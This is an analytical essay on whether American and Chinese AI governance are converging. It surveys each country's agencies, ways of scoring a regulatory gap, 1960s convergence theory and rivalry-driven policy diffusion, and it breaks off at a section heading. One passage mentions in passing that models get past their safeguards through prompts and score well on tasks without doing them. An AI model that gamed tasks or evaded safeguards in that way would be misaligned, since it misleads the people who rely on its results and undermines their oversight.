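# Will American and Chinese AI Governance Converge or Diverge?

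## How the two countries govern AI, and how to tell whether they are converging

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI models are based in the United States and China, and both governments try to influence what those companies make, sell and release. A country's AI governance regime includes every means it uses to do this, from laws and agencies to informal pressure and the duties it places on companies. Whether the American and Chinese regimes are growing more alike is an open question. In the 1960s, many social scientists held that industrial technology pushes capitalist and communist societies towards similar institutions, and AI is a new test of that theory. Rivals may also copy each other, whatever the technology. The objection to both ideas is that a one-party state and a federal democracy will use the same technology differently.

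In both Beijing and Washington, many actors share decisions about AI. The usual shorthand, that China regulates AI and America does not, is therefore a poor guide to who decides, though it is roughly right about the volume of regulation. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written round table of China specialists, describes China as hands-on, with dozens of regulatory documents, and the United States as hands-off, relying mostly on pre-existing law.

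### Who governs AI in China

China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs government bodies and can also influence companies from within. Ministries and regulators write almost all the AI rules, but the Party holds the real power. Party commissions rank above the ministries and give political direction and approval but seldom deal with the details, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy by the China analyst Sheehan, published after the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

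The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, takes the lead in writing and enforcing the binding rules. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) notes that the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. That second role explains a good deal about the CAC's concerns.

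The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, apparently got the job of coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, though nobody announced this and outsiders do not know how well the arrangement works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses, co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of their technical content. It often works with other agencies. In April 2026, it and nine others jointly issued measures on ethics review, which Geopolitechs described in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The Ministry of Science and Technology led in the early years and now mostly advises the Party leadership. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, which require government permission before goods or technology go to foreigners.

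Standards committees fill in the details that China's rules leave vague. The most important one for model testing is TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC. An MIIT vice minister cited nearly 200 key AI standards in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), and the market regulator claims to lead work on 78 international AI standards in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). These are the agencies' own counts, and they don't show how many of the standards are binding. China has no single national AI law, but work on one is set to speed up, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

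### Who governs AI in the United States

The White House sets federal AI policy through executive orders and agreements with companies. When it unveiled an accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that follows up on the accord. The six signatories' pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

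The Commerce Department runs the American export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI knows more about testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, than any other part of the government. It tests them by agreement with the labs and has no power to license or block them. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. News reports now call the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

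The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director want a large say over models that can find and exploit software flaws. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so federal policy rests on older agency powers and on orders that a new president can revoke, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order in January 2025. States supply many of the binding rules. The president has claimed the power to override them by executive order, but the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says it is uncertain whether that claim will hold up under the Constitution. Courts can rule on that question, and they also hear the lawsuits that Americans have long used to deal with harm from internet companies.

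Asia Society finds the same flaw in both capitals, where the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the ones with authority. This similarity is not yet evidence of convergence, because the two governments could have been just as alike ten years ago.

### Measuring a gap

Convergence is a shrinking difference between two regimes, over time, on a stated feature. Divergence is a growing one. Suppose some scale gives the United States a score U(t) on the feature at date t, and China a score C(t). Then

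gap(t) = |U(t) − C(t)|

and the regimes converged between two dates if the gap is smaller at the later one. Anyone who claims convergence owes the reader a feature and two dates, and ought to add which side moved. A gap can close because Washington tightened or because Beijing loosened, and those are very different histories. Both can also move the same way by the same amount. The headlines then look alike and the gap stays where it was.

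Whether the two countries appear to be converging can depend on when the comparison starts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation in China. A comparison that starts in 2018 therefore begins with two lightly regulated AI industries and then shows China diverging. One that starts in late 2023, when China's rules for generative AI were already in place, begins with a wide gap that has more room to shrink. The choice of date also matters on the American side, because Biden's order was in force in December 2024 but gone by the end of January 2025.

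*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable scoring method. It takes each country's whole portfolio of official instruments as of a cutoff date, scores it against written anchors in a fixed order, and records legal force separately, since a detailed voluntary guideline and an enforceable duty can describe the same conduct. It also requires a declared scope, which matters a great deal here because leaving out the American states would remove many binding rules from the US side. The method scores only the text of the instruments, so a rule that officials enforce strictly gets the same score as one they ignore.

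Wording is an even worse guide. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but some agencies still write "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A program that compared the vocabulary of American and Chinese documents would detect a sudden divergence that autumn, even if no company's duties had changed.

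### Four questions to ask of each case

Even an honest score for a policy tool leaves most of the matter open, because the same tool can sit inside very different systems. So each case needs four questions:

1. What tool does the government use?
2. Who decides, and under what law?
3. Who can refuse, or overturn the decision?
4. What is the tool for?

Both countries now have government testing of AI models before release, but they differ in who oversees it, whether it is mandatory, and what it is for. The CAC, which answers to a Party commission, requires testing for AI services offered to the public. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of certain frontier models to give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access, which they may decline to do. The order puts security agencies in charge, with CAISI alongside. Sheehan traces the CAC's testing to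 "content security", which means keeping AI output within China's existing controls on what people may read and say online. American testing is mainly for cyber capabilities.

These answers can change at different times. Over the past two years or so, the CAC and its standards bodies have widened their attention to include AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control, so the two purposes may be moving closer while the answer on refusal stays the same. "The state decides" is also only part of the Chinese answer. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* covers research in which Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help shape the guardrails.

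Companies' ability to refuse their governments needs the most care to compare. Chinese courts do rule against companies. One in Hangzhou recently found that a firm had acted illegally when it dismissed a worker whose job, the firm said, AI could largely do. But that ruling went against an employer, so it doesn't show whether a company can get out of a demand from the state, which is what this comparison needs to establish. For the United States, it also needs to establish whether a company can realistically turn down a "voluntary" request.

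A missing institution can also mislead, because a different one may do the same job. Political scientists call this a functional equivalent. China has no government testing centre like the American CAISI. It does have the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes that appeared in February 2025. The network itself does no testing, but several of its members do. The gap between the two countries is therefore as wide as possible if they are scored on having a government testing centre, but much smaller if they are scored on having competent people test frontier models.

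### An example with invented numbers

All scores in this example are invented. Each of the five tools gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is voluntary and 2 if it is binding.

| Tool (invented scores) | US, early | China, early | Gap | US, late | China, late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Labels on AI-made content | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Registration of models | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
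| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside audits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The early gaps add up to 7, an average of 1.4, and the late gaps add up to 3, an average of 0.6, so the total gap between the two countries' tools shrank by more than half. The convergence came from changes in the United States, whose total rose from 1 to 6 while China's rose from 8 to 9. China's single step, on incident reporting, did not narrow the gap because the United States took the same step.

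Refusal should be scored on its own scale. A country scores 2 if a company can decline a government demand or have an independent court overturn it, 1 if it can do so only on narrow grounds, and 0 if it can do neither. If the United States scores 2 and China 0 at both dates, the refusal gap stays at 2. Averaging the gaps on the two measures would show a fall from 1.7 to 1.3, which could be reported as convergence even though the refusal gap has not changed.

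If we count only binding rules in the same table, scoring 1 for binding and 0 for anything else, the average gap is 0.6 in both the early and late periods. All the convergence therefore came from voluntary American schemes. Whether that counts as convergence depends on how much a voluntary scheme is worth, which arithmetic can't settle.

### Why a closing gap does not explain itself

If a real gap does close, both countries may have copied a third party. The European Union is the obvious candidate. Its AI Act sorts systems into legally defined tiers of risk, which, according to the University of Turku account, serve as a reference for regulators elsewhere, and multinational companies often adopt EU rules as their baseline. Dates are of little help in establishing whether China copied the Act, because China issued binding rules on deepfakes in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, before the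 Act entered into force in August 2024 but after the EU published a draft in 2021. Ruling copying in or out requires the drafting history.

Both governments may instead have reacted to the same shock. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it judged too dangerous for cybersecurity to release to the public. Members of a US administration that had opposed restrictions began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and the June order followed. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it, according to ChinaFile. Reacting to the same event does not necessarily make the two governments more alike; it matters what each is still doing two years later. A common shock can also lead a government to loosen control. ChatGPT's debut alarmed Chinese leaders about their lag behind the United States, and they shifted the balance back towards encouraging technology companies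 after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

The sample is also only two countries, so almost any explanation can be made to fit afterwards. Scoring fifty features instead of five helps less than it seems to, because a single change of president can shift a dozen of them in a week. Comparing other countries is more useful. Japan and South Korea are both democracies with access to much the same technology, yet South Korea's AI statute, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on developers, while Japan's 2025 act has no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Neither the technology nor the type of government by itself determines how legally binding the rules are.

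### What each explanation predicts

If shared technology is causing convergence, both countries should adopt similar tools for governing AI soon after the same technical advance, and so should countries that have no rival. The stronger version of the theory also expects the two countries to grow more alike in who decides and who can refuse. If their tools converge but they still differ for decades on who can refuse, that would refute the stronger version but not the weaker one, which predicts only similar tools.

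If rivalry is making the two countries' rules more alike, the similarities should be greatest where national security is at stake, in chips, cyber capabilities and access to the best models. One government should act after the other does, and its officials should cite the other country as the reason. Countries outside the rivalry should show less of this pattern. Rivalry could also lead both governments to regulate very little, if each is afraid of losing. The White House's AI framework of March 2026, for example, presents light oversight as a means of "ensuring American AI dominance".

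If political systems keep the two countries' AI governance apart, each can freely adopt the other's policy tools, but they will still differ in what the tools are for and in whether companies can refuse the government. We should also expect each government to treat AI much as it treated earlier technology. Some evidence already supports this explanation. The ChinaFile contributor who contrasted the hands-on and hands-off approaches adds that neither departs from how each country regulated the internet. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) argues that Chinese models have the Party's information controls built in. The explanation would be in doubt if American companies lost the practical ability to refuse their government, or if Chinese companies gained it.

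## The argument that shared technology makes institutions alike

The best-known statements of convergence theory appeared between 1960 and 1968. They disagree about why capitalist and communist countries should grow alike, and some of their reasons apply to AI better than others. Weinberg (1969), in *The Problem of the Convergence of Industrial Societies*, traced the underlying idea back to eighteenth-century French philosophers, who thought people were the same everywhere and expected their institutions to become so too. Weinberg also complained that scholars sometimes assumed industrial societies were becoming alike instead of investigating whether they were.

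### Four versions from the 1960s

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the American labour economists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers argued that industry has a logic of its own. In their account, production methods keep changing, so workers need repeated retraining and many more people need schooling, especially in engineering, medicine and management. Work splits into finely graded occupations, cities grow, and government expands to provide public services and administer the "web of rules" of a complex economy. According to *Convergence Theories*, an encyclopedia survey of this literature, the four expected these changes under any political ideology. They were replying to Marxists, who treated industrial society and capitalism as the same thing.

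They called the destination "pluralistic industrialism", a society in which the state, managers and occupational groups all hold some power. A capitalist country would get there by expanding government and adding rules, and a communist one by letting managers and professionals take over some of the state's decisions. The book is more cautious than its reputation suggests, since its last chapter lists forces that would keep countries different, including existing institutions, culture and when they industrialized. Weinberg notes that it also distinguishes five kinds of elite that might lead industrialization, from the middle class to revolutionary intellectuals.

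Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist and later a Nobel laureate, attributed convergence mostly to learning. Tinbergen (1961) put the idea forward cautiously in *Do Communist and Free Economies Show a Converging Pattern?*, and Ritter's *Konvergenz der Wirtschaftssysteme* later summarised the changes Tinbergen had in mind. In the West, the public sector was growing, governments used their budgets to smooth out booms and slumps, and businesses had less freedom to make their own decisions. In the East, planners had come to accept that management is a specialised job, and had begun to link wages to productivity and include interest in their costs. They had also taken up econometrics, which they had once denounced as capitalist.

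By 1965 Tinbergen was bolder. He told a German conference that the goals of East and West were drawing together and that only one of the many conceivable economic structures is optimal, so both sides would gradually reach it. He meant a mixed economy. *Planning, Economic*, an encyclopedia article that cites him, gets to the same answer by asking which institutions maximise welfare within the limits that technology and psychology set. In symbols, the best institutions for a country are

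s* = argmax W(s; T, g)

where s is a set of institutions, T the technology, g the country's goals, and W a measure of how well the institutions serve those goals. Two countries with the same T arrive at the same s* only if they also share their goals, if a single s gives the maximum, and if something actually moves them towards it.

Ritter disputes the assumption about goals. He argues that an economic order settles, for example, how far people may pursue their own ends at the expense of others, so nobody can call one order the best without first ranking goals. People also value some parts of an order, such as private property, for their own sake. He accepts that individual instruments can be neutral and serve different ends. *Sometime the Twain Shall Meet* (2021), a chapter in a book on Tinbergen's career, treats the whole theory as primarily a moral argument about the best order. Tinbergen's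 daughter and son-in-law wrote a critique of the theory.

John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that the "imperatives of technology and organization, not the images of ideology" shape an economy (quoted in *The New York Review of Books*). In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that a firm making cars or aircraft has to plan prices and demand rather than leave them to the market, because it ties up capital and engineers for years before the first sale. Soviet planners did this by fixing prices, allotting flats and making people queue for goods or wait for a car. American corporations set their own prices and advertised. Galbraith called these "differences in method rather than purpose".

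He also expected firms to become more alike internally. An organisation that pools the knowledge of many specialists works badly when uninformed outsiders overrule it. American firms therefore kept shareholders out of decisions, and Soviet enterprises were trying to do the same to state officials. Power would pass to what he called the technostructure, meaning everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a group decision. The American state would have to keep total demand, wages and prices stable and educate the workforce. Time's essay on the theory, *Convergence*, summed up his forecast as more intellectual freedom for Russians and more planning and central control for Americans.

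Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued for convergence as a way to reduce shared dangers. In his 1968 essay *Reflections on Progress, Co-existence and Intellectual Freedom*, he wrote that nuclear war, hunger and pollution threatened everyone, and that the division of the world into camps made them worse. The essay circulated in typescript in the Soviet Union, then appeared in the *New York Times*, and he lost his security clearance that summer. In a 1972 postscript, included in the Council of Europe's collection *Andrei Sakharov's vision and world view*, he wrote that capitalist countries had to protect workers better and reduce the influence of militarism on politics. Socialist countries had to demilitarise their economies, reduce the role of their "messianic ideology" and weaken the monopoly of the Party and state over production and culture. As late as 1980, in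 a statement that Yankelevich quotes, Sakharov called peaceful convergence the main condition for avoiding thermonuclear catastrophe.

Sakharov was saying what the two systems must do to survive, not predicting how factories would change them. Zweynert, in *Shestidesyatniki Economics, the Idea of Convergence, and Perestroika*, therefore separates Sakharov's political and moral version of convergence from the economic version of Tinbergen and Galbraith. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn drew the distinction more harshly. In a reply printed in Time's *Solzhenitsyn Resumes the Dialogue*, he called the hope "a moral yearning" and warned that two societies with vices of their own might merge into one "doubly immoral through cross-fertilization". Sakharov excluded ideologies that reject all compromise from the collaboration he wanted, citing Maoism as an example.

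### The argument in steps

Without what is particular to each author, the technological argument runs like this:

1. A technology sets tasks that everyone who uses it has to perform.
2. Those tasks need particular skills and a particular kind of organisation.
3. Competition removes whatever does not fit.
4. So countries that use the same technology come to have similar institutions.

The weakest part of the argument is premise 2's claim about organisation. A steelworks needs metallurgists whether it belongs to a joint-stock company or a ministry. The technology constrains skills quite tightly but organisation much more loosely, and the conclusion holds only if it constrains both tightly.

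Premise 3 is shaky too. A firm that can't sell its goods goes bankrupt in a few years, but a government with ill-fitting institutions can go on taxing, borrowing and censoring for decades. (Competition between states is best kept apart as a separate cause, since it could push two countries together even where the technology left them free to differ.)

In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg (2002) disputes the assumption behind premise 1. He argues that convergence theorists take for granted that technology develops along the same path in every society, and that culture can only speed it up or slow it down. If societies help to choose their technology, then two countries may share one partly because they already wanted similar things. He also objects to how the theory's supporters interpret cases. They say that a government ideology that helps the economy grow happened to coincide with what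 technology required, and they call one that leads elsewhere a temporary aberration, so they would find convergence whatever happened.

Galbraith's determinism was also hard to reconcile with his politics. *Galbraith on the New Capitalism*, a review of the book, found it oddly inconsistent because it presents the industrial system as the product of technology and then asks for changes to it. Galbraith's partial answer was that educators and scientists should break the big corporations' monopoly on deciding society's purpose, which he thought compatible with the system's survival. But this concedes a great deal, because if politics can still choose the purpose, the same organisations can serve different purposes in different countries.

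### Critics, and what the theory's defenders gave up

The British sociologist John Goldthorpe thought the theory had the relationship between politics and society backwards. In a 1964 paper on social stratification, he argued that markets largely produced the ranking of jobs and incomes in the West, whereas Soviet leaders adjusted theirs to suit the Party's aims. Two countries with similar factories could therefore have similar pay scales for different reasons, and Soviet leaders could change theirs whenever they wanted.

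Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington compared how the American and Soviet governments chose their leaders and made policy in *Political Power: USA/USSR* (1964). They concluded that both systems were evolving, but not towards each other. Each had succeeded by its own standards, so neither had much reason to make the drastic changes needed to meet in the middle. They also noted that most theories of convergence actually predicted that one side would give up its system and adopt the other's.

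The most useful evidence comes from places with the same technology but different politics. *Time* compared Detroit under Roosevelt with Essen under Hitler. *Convergence Theories* reports a more careful comparison, Gallie's study of oil refineries in Britain and France. Refinery equipment leaves little room for national style, yet the workers' attitudes to authority differed consistently between the two countries. Weinberg calls Manning Nash's work on Cantel, a Maya town in Guatemala with a large textile mill, about the best experiment anyone could find outside a laboratory. Nash reported that the town accepted the factory and kept much of its old way of life, which seems to have surprised even him.

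In *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism*, the Marxist political scientist Ralph Miliband (1968) doubted that experts were in charge at all. He found no concrete evidence in Galbraith's book that the technostructure ruled. *Fortune* had reported that individuals or single families held controlling stakes in roughly 150 of America's 500 largest industrial companies. Miliband argued that experts work out how to carry out policies that other people have chosen. Asia Society found a split between testing expertise and authority in both Washington and Beijing, which fits his account.

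Soviet economists objected to how the theory treated ownership. According to Zweynert, Seva Khavina complained in 1963 that it equated the collective property of capitalist shareholders with socialist public property. She was defending the official line, but her objection still deserves an answer. A manager whom shareholders can dismiss is in a different position from one whom a ministry can dismiss, even if both work on the same production schedule.

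All of these objections concern functional equivalents, which are different institutions that do the same job. The American sociologist Robert Merton had made the general point in 1949, and Galbraith's own examples illustrate it better than his critics' do. Advertising and queues both bring demand into line with supply. Moscow and Detroit had converged in the jobs their institutions did, but not in who decided and who could refuse, because an American could ignore the advertisement and a Russian could do nothing about the queue.

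How much similarity to expect therefore depends on how many arrangements would work. Weinberg cites an old idea on this, the anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser's "principle of limited possibilities" (1913). Where practical conditions allow only a few forms of a thing, peoples who have never met will sometimes hit on the same one. Suppose that n arrangements would do a job equally well and that two countries each pick one at random. They match with probability 1/n, which is certainty when n is 1 and one chance in five when n is 5. Now take six separate problems with three workable solutions each. The two countries will match on two of the six on average, and the chance of at least one match is

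1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.91

even though nothing has pushed them together. A handful of matching institutions is thus weak evidence that technology forced them. Real governments don't pick at random, of course. They tend to take whichever workable arrangement is closest to what they already have, and this should make matches rarer between very different political systems.

The theory's defenders replied by narrowing it. Alex Inkeles, an American sociologist, divided society into five parts, including production, popular attitudes, and political and economic control, and accepted that they might change at different speeds or even in opposite directions. He and Sirowy examined 30 features of education systems in 73 countries and found marked convergence in 14 features and divergence in one. Only about half of the aspects of family life he studied showed any convergence. Technology may not fully explain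 even the convergence in education, because Inkeles and Sirowy found that ideas about education also spread through bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD.

*Convergence Theories* also cites O'Connor's comparison of welfare spending in economically developed countries from 1960 to 1980, which found that they had adopted apparently similar programmes while their welfare effort grew further apart. Counting AI laws could likewise miss differences in how the two countries govern AI in practice. Treiman, also cited there, found that people in some sixty countries, including those with little industry, rank occupations by prestige in much the same order. Modern industry can't have caused that similarity, though it may have strengthened it, since countries at similar levels of industrialisation agreed more closely.

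Kerr himself retreated in *The Future of Industrial Societies* (1983). He now found a good deal of convergence in what people know, how they produce things, and how they work and live, but much less in economic structure, political structure and belief, which is roughly what critics had said twenty years earlier. The surviving part of the theory predicts that societies will be most alike in the activities that depend most directly on technology, and less alike in others. The right to refuse a government's demand depends little on technology, so the theory gives little reason to expect convergence there.

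### The strongest case for AI

Feenberg finds a modest version of the theory the most plausible on its face. In this version, industrial societies that use the same technologies tend to grow more similar in the areas of life that technical requirements affect. Extending the argument to AI requires technical facts that hold equally in China and the United States, and a reason to think that each one leaves a government little choice.

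American and Chinese developers train large neural networks by much the same methods, on specialised chips that do the same kind of arithmetic whether Nvidia or Huawei makes them. Developers can count the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, and the total is its training compute. Big training runs are also hard to hide, because they take many chips and a lot of electricity. Proponents infer that every serious government will end up with a register of large training runs and a threshold measured in FLOPs.

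The shared methods make such a register possible but don't require governments to keep one. Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order, although the technology had not changed. China's main filing rules for AI services apply to services offered to the public that could sway opinion, regardless of how much computing went into them.

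Models from the two countries also fail in similar ways. They present false claims as fact, users can get past their safeguards with certain prompts, and they sometimes find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Nobody can yet rule out such failures by inspecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone who wants to know how a model behaves has to run it. The technology therefore comes close to forcing both countries to set up testing by experts.

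It does not determine whether those people work for a regulator, the developer, an outside auditor or an insurer. In Goldenweiser's terms, there is about one workable way to find out how a model behaves, but there are at least four workable choices of who does it. Politics also partly determines what counts as a failure. A chatbot that accurately describes the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would pass a test in California but fail one in Beijing.

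The dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons depend less on a country's politics. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, users in every country are exposed, and pathogens cross borders. Proponents expect these dangers to force governments to restrict access to the most capable models and to put security agencies in charge of testing them, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons and software flaws is secret.

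They have a good point about the knowledge, but restricting access is only one defence. A government can also get software patched faster or require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and neither measure requires control over anyone's model. It may also want the offensive cyber capability for itself, which would give it a reason to keep the model available to its own agencies while denying it to others. Both governments face the same hazard but can respond in several ways, some of which make the other side less safe.

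Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies in each country can do it. The argument is that this forces the state to deal directly with each developer, since there is little point in writing general rules for thousands of firms when officials can easily contact the few that matter. Eastern Europe's planners saw a similar advantage when they grouped state enterprises into industry associations, a reform that was nominally a decentralisation. According to Ritter, one reason for the grouping was that the central authorities could watch a few hundred associations more easily than a multitude of separate enterprises.

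A small number of developers is easy to supervise, whatever kind of supervision a government prefers. It can license them, take stakes in them, sign voluntary agreements with them or leave them alone. The developers also have some leverage, because a government that depends on three or four suppliers can't easily punish one of them. The effect of that leverage depends on whether a company can go to court or take its business elsewhere, and training costs don't determine either.

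The technical fact that most plausibly constrains governments is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later. A regulator can wait for car accidents and then order a recall, but the last chance to control who uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, comes before release. A government that wants such control must therefore act early, and must also care about how well developers guard their weights against theft.

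The technology therefore determines when a government must act if it wants control, but not whether it wants control. A government that thinks the benefits of open release outweigh the risks can choose to have no check. The timing also doesn't determine who decides, which could be a ministry whose refusal is final, an agency whose refusal a court can overturn, or the company itself.

The irreversible release of model weights also affects other countries. If American officials persuade a company to hold a model back and a Chinese developer then publishes the weights of a comparable one, the American restraint has only delayed the release of such a model by a few months. An American release could undercut Chinese restraint in the same way. Kerr and Galbraith did not have this kind of effect in mind, since bad management at a Soviet steelworks did not harm Americans. Sakharov was concerned with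 dangers that crossed borders, and he inferred from them that the two governments would have to change deliberately and make some sacrifices. Applied to AI, his reasoning gives both governments a motive to agree on a common rule for releasing weights, but it gives no grounds for predicting that they will.

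## The argument that rivalry makes the two governments alike

Two governments can also grow alike because each fears the other, even where the technology leaves them free to differ. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of this argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no higher authority to protect them, he argued, so each has to watch the others and match whatever works. "Competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors," he wrote. One of his examples was the Prussian general staff system, which the main continental powers and Japan copied after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributed to their distance from the contest.

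A general staff is a way of running an army, so the French Republic and the Austrian monarchy could each adopt one without changing who ruled. Waltz's argument therefore gives good reason to expect rivals to adopt similar tools, at least in military matters, but weaker reason to expect other similarities.

Lasswell (1941), in *The Garrison State*, expected rivalry to change who rules as well. He pictured constant danger moving power from businessmen, who are skilled in bargaining, to soldiers, who are skilled in violence. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as troops, so the whole nation would become one military enterprise. Its rulers would abolish legislatures, absorb independent associations into the government and judge every social change by how much it added to fighting strength. They would also have to learn to manage factories and public relations. Lasswell thought the state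 could keep using democratic language after it stopped practicing democracy, because a dictator can still speak in the people's name.

He described this as probable but did not forecast it, and he named Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States as candidates. The Cold War was a fair test of whether it would happen in the United States. The country built an enormous military establishment and a large secret bureaucracy, but it kept its elections, a Congress that could cut the defence budget, and privately owned arms makers. It even ended conscription in 1973, while the rivalry continued.

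### Four ways one government's choice can affect the other's

Similar laws in two countries don't show that either government was reacting to the other, since each might have had its own scandal about chatbots and children. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use the word "diffusion" only when earlier choices abroad systematically affect a government's decision. They assume that each government decided independently unless the evidence shows otherwise. Rivalry could lead one government's choices to affect the other's through economic competition, imitation, learning or coercion, and these leave different evidence.

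Under economic competition, a government changes a rule because a competitor's lighter rule is drawing away investment or exports. This can happen only if the rule affects business fairly quickly and officials can see the effect. Simmons and colleagues complain that most researchers only measure how open an economy is to trade. They want to know whether a country changes its policy after its particular competitors have changed theirs. If this kind of competition shapes AI policy, we would expect China to loosen a costly rule soon after the United States does, and sooner than countries with no AI industry to protect. The traditional threat that a company will move abroad hardly applies here, since no American lab is going to move to Shenzhen to escape Californian law. The two countries compete for customers in other countries.

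Governments can also imitate each other without any such calculation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations unsure of what works copy others that look successful or legitimate. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), a survey of the rival theories, covers the related view that expert communities and international organisations define what counts as progress. An imitator copies a leader because of its standing and pays little attention to its results. Signs of imitation would be a new agency with a foreign agency's name but none of its powers, or a government keeping a policy after it has visibly failed abroad.

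Learning depends on results. Suppose Chinese officials think the odds are 1 to 3 that voluntary testing catches dangerous models. They then see American testers catch one, which is four times as likely if the scheme works as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule the new odds are

(1/3) × 4 = 4/3

so their confidence rises from 25% to about 57%. A bad result should lower it, and this is what distinguishes learning from imitation: governments that learn adopt a policy more often after it succeeds elsewhere and less often after it fails. Rivals are poor teachers, however, because they hide their results. Now that the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research, Chinese officials have less to learn from.

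Coercion means that a powerful country uses penalties or rewards to make a weaker one adopt a policy it would otherwise have refused. Simmons and colleagues say that to prove coercion, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy, and trace how the pressure reached the government that gave in. China and the United States are both too strong to coerce each other effectively. Washington uses export controls on chips to slow Chinese AI, which is different from demanding that Beijing rewrite its AI rules. Smaller countries that depend on one of the two are more likely targets.

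In the conclusion to a book on policy diffusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and imitation, and think rational learning requires more information than governments usually have. Competition was clearest where investors could connect a policy directly to their returns, as with taxes. Few AI safety rules affect anyone's profits so directly.

### Rivalry can loosen rules or tighten control

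The usual forecast is that rivals will loosen their rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief behind this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents think getting ahead a month sooner makes a country safer than oversight would, so the country should win first and regulate later. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law. That year OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

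Statements like these are weak evidence that China caused anything. Companies would have wanted lighter rules anyway, and China is the most persuasive reason they can give to a politician. Abiri himself thinks the idea persists because it suits the companies.

He finds a narrower version of it in Beijing. The first draft of China's generative AI rules, from April 2023, would have required services to get a licence in advance. The final version in July dropped the blanket licensing and an accuracy clause that developers could not realistically have met. It kept the requirements to file algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values".

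The dates don't fit a simple race to deregulate. Beijing loosened its draft in July 2023, while Washington was moving toward Biden's October order, which added duties. Chinese leaders were worried about an American product, ChatGPT, not any American rule. Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 also has a domestic explanation, since the 2024 Republican platform had promised it.

A government racing its rival also drops the rules it values least. Beijing dropped licensing and the accuracy clause but kept political censorship. Washington dropped the requirement to report large training runs. Such a race leaves both countries with fewer rules, and the remaining rules may have less in common than before.

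Fear of a rival can also lead a government to take more control. It may give its security agencies a say over releases, or buy stakes in companies it depends on, as Washington did with Intel. But if rivalry can explain both looser and tighter control, it will fit almost anything that happens, unless supporters of the argument say beforehand which to expect. A reasonable rule is that rivalry leads governments to loosen rules that slow their own companies and tighten control over anything the rival could steal, buy or use in an attack. That would explain why the Trump administration has combined light regulation of AI products with a testing scheme under security agencies. It would not explain a government that sold its rival the most sensitive technology while imposing heavy consumer protection rules on its own companies.

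### The race to deregulate as a game

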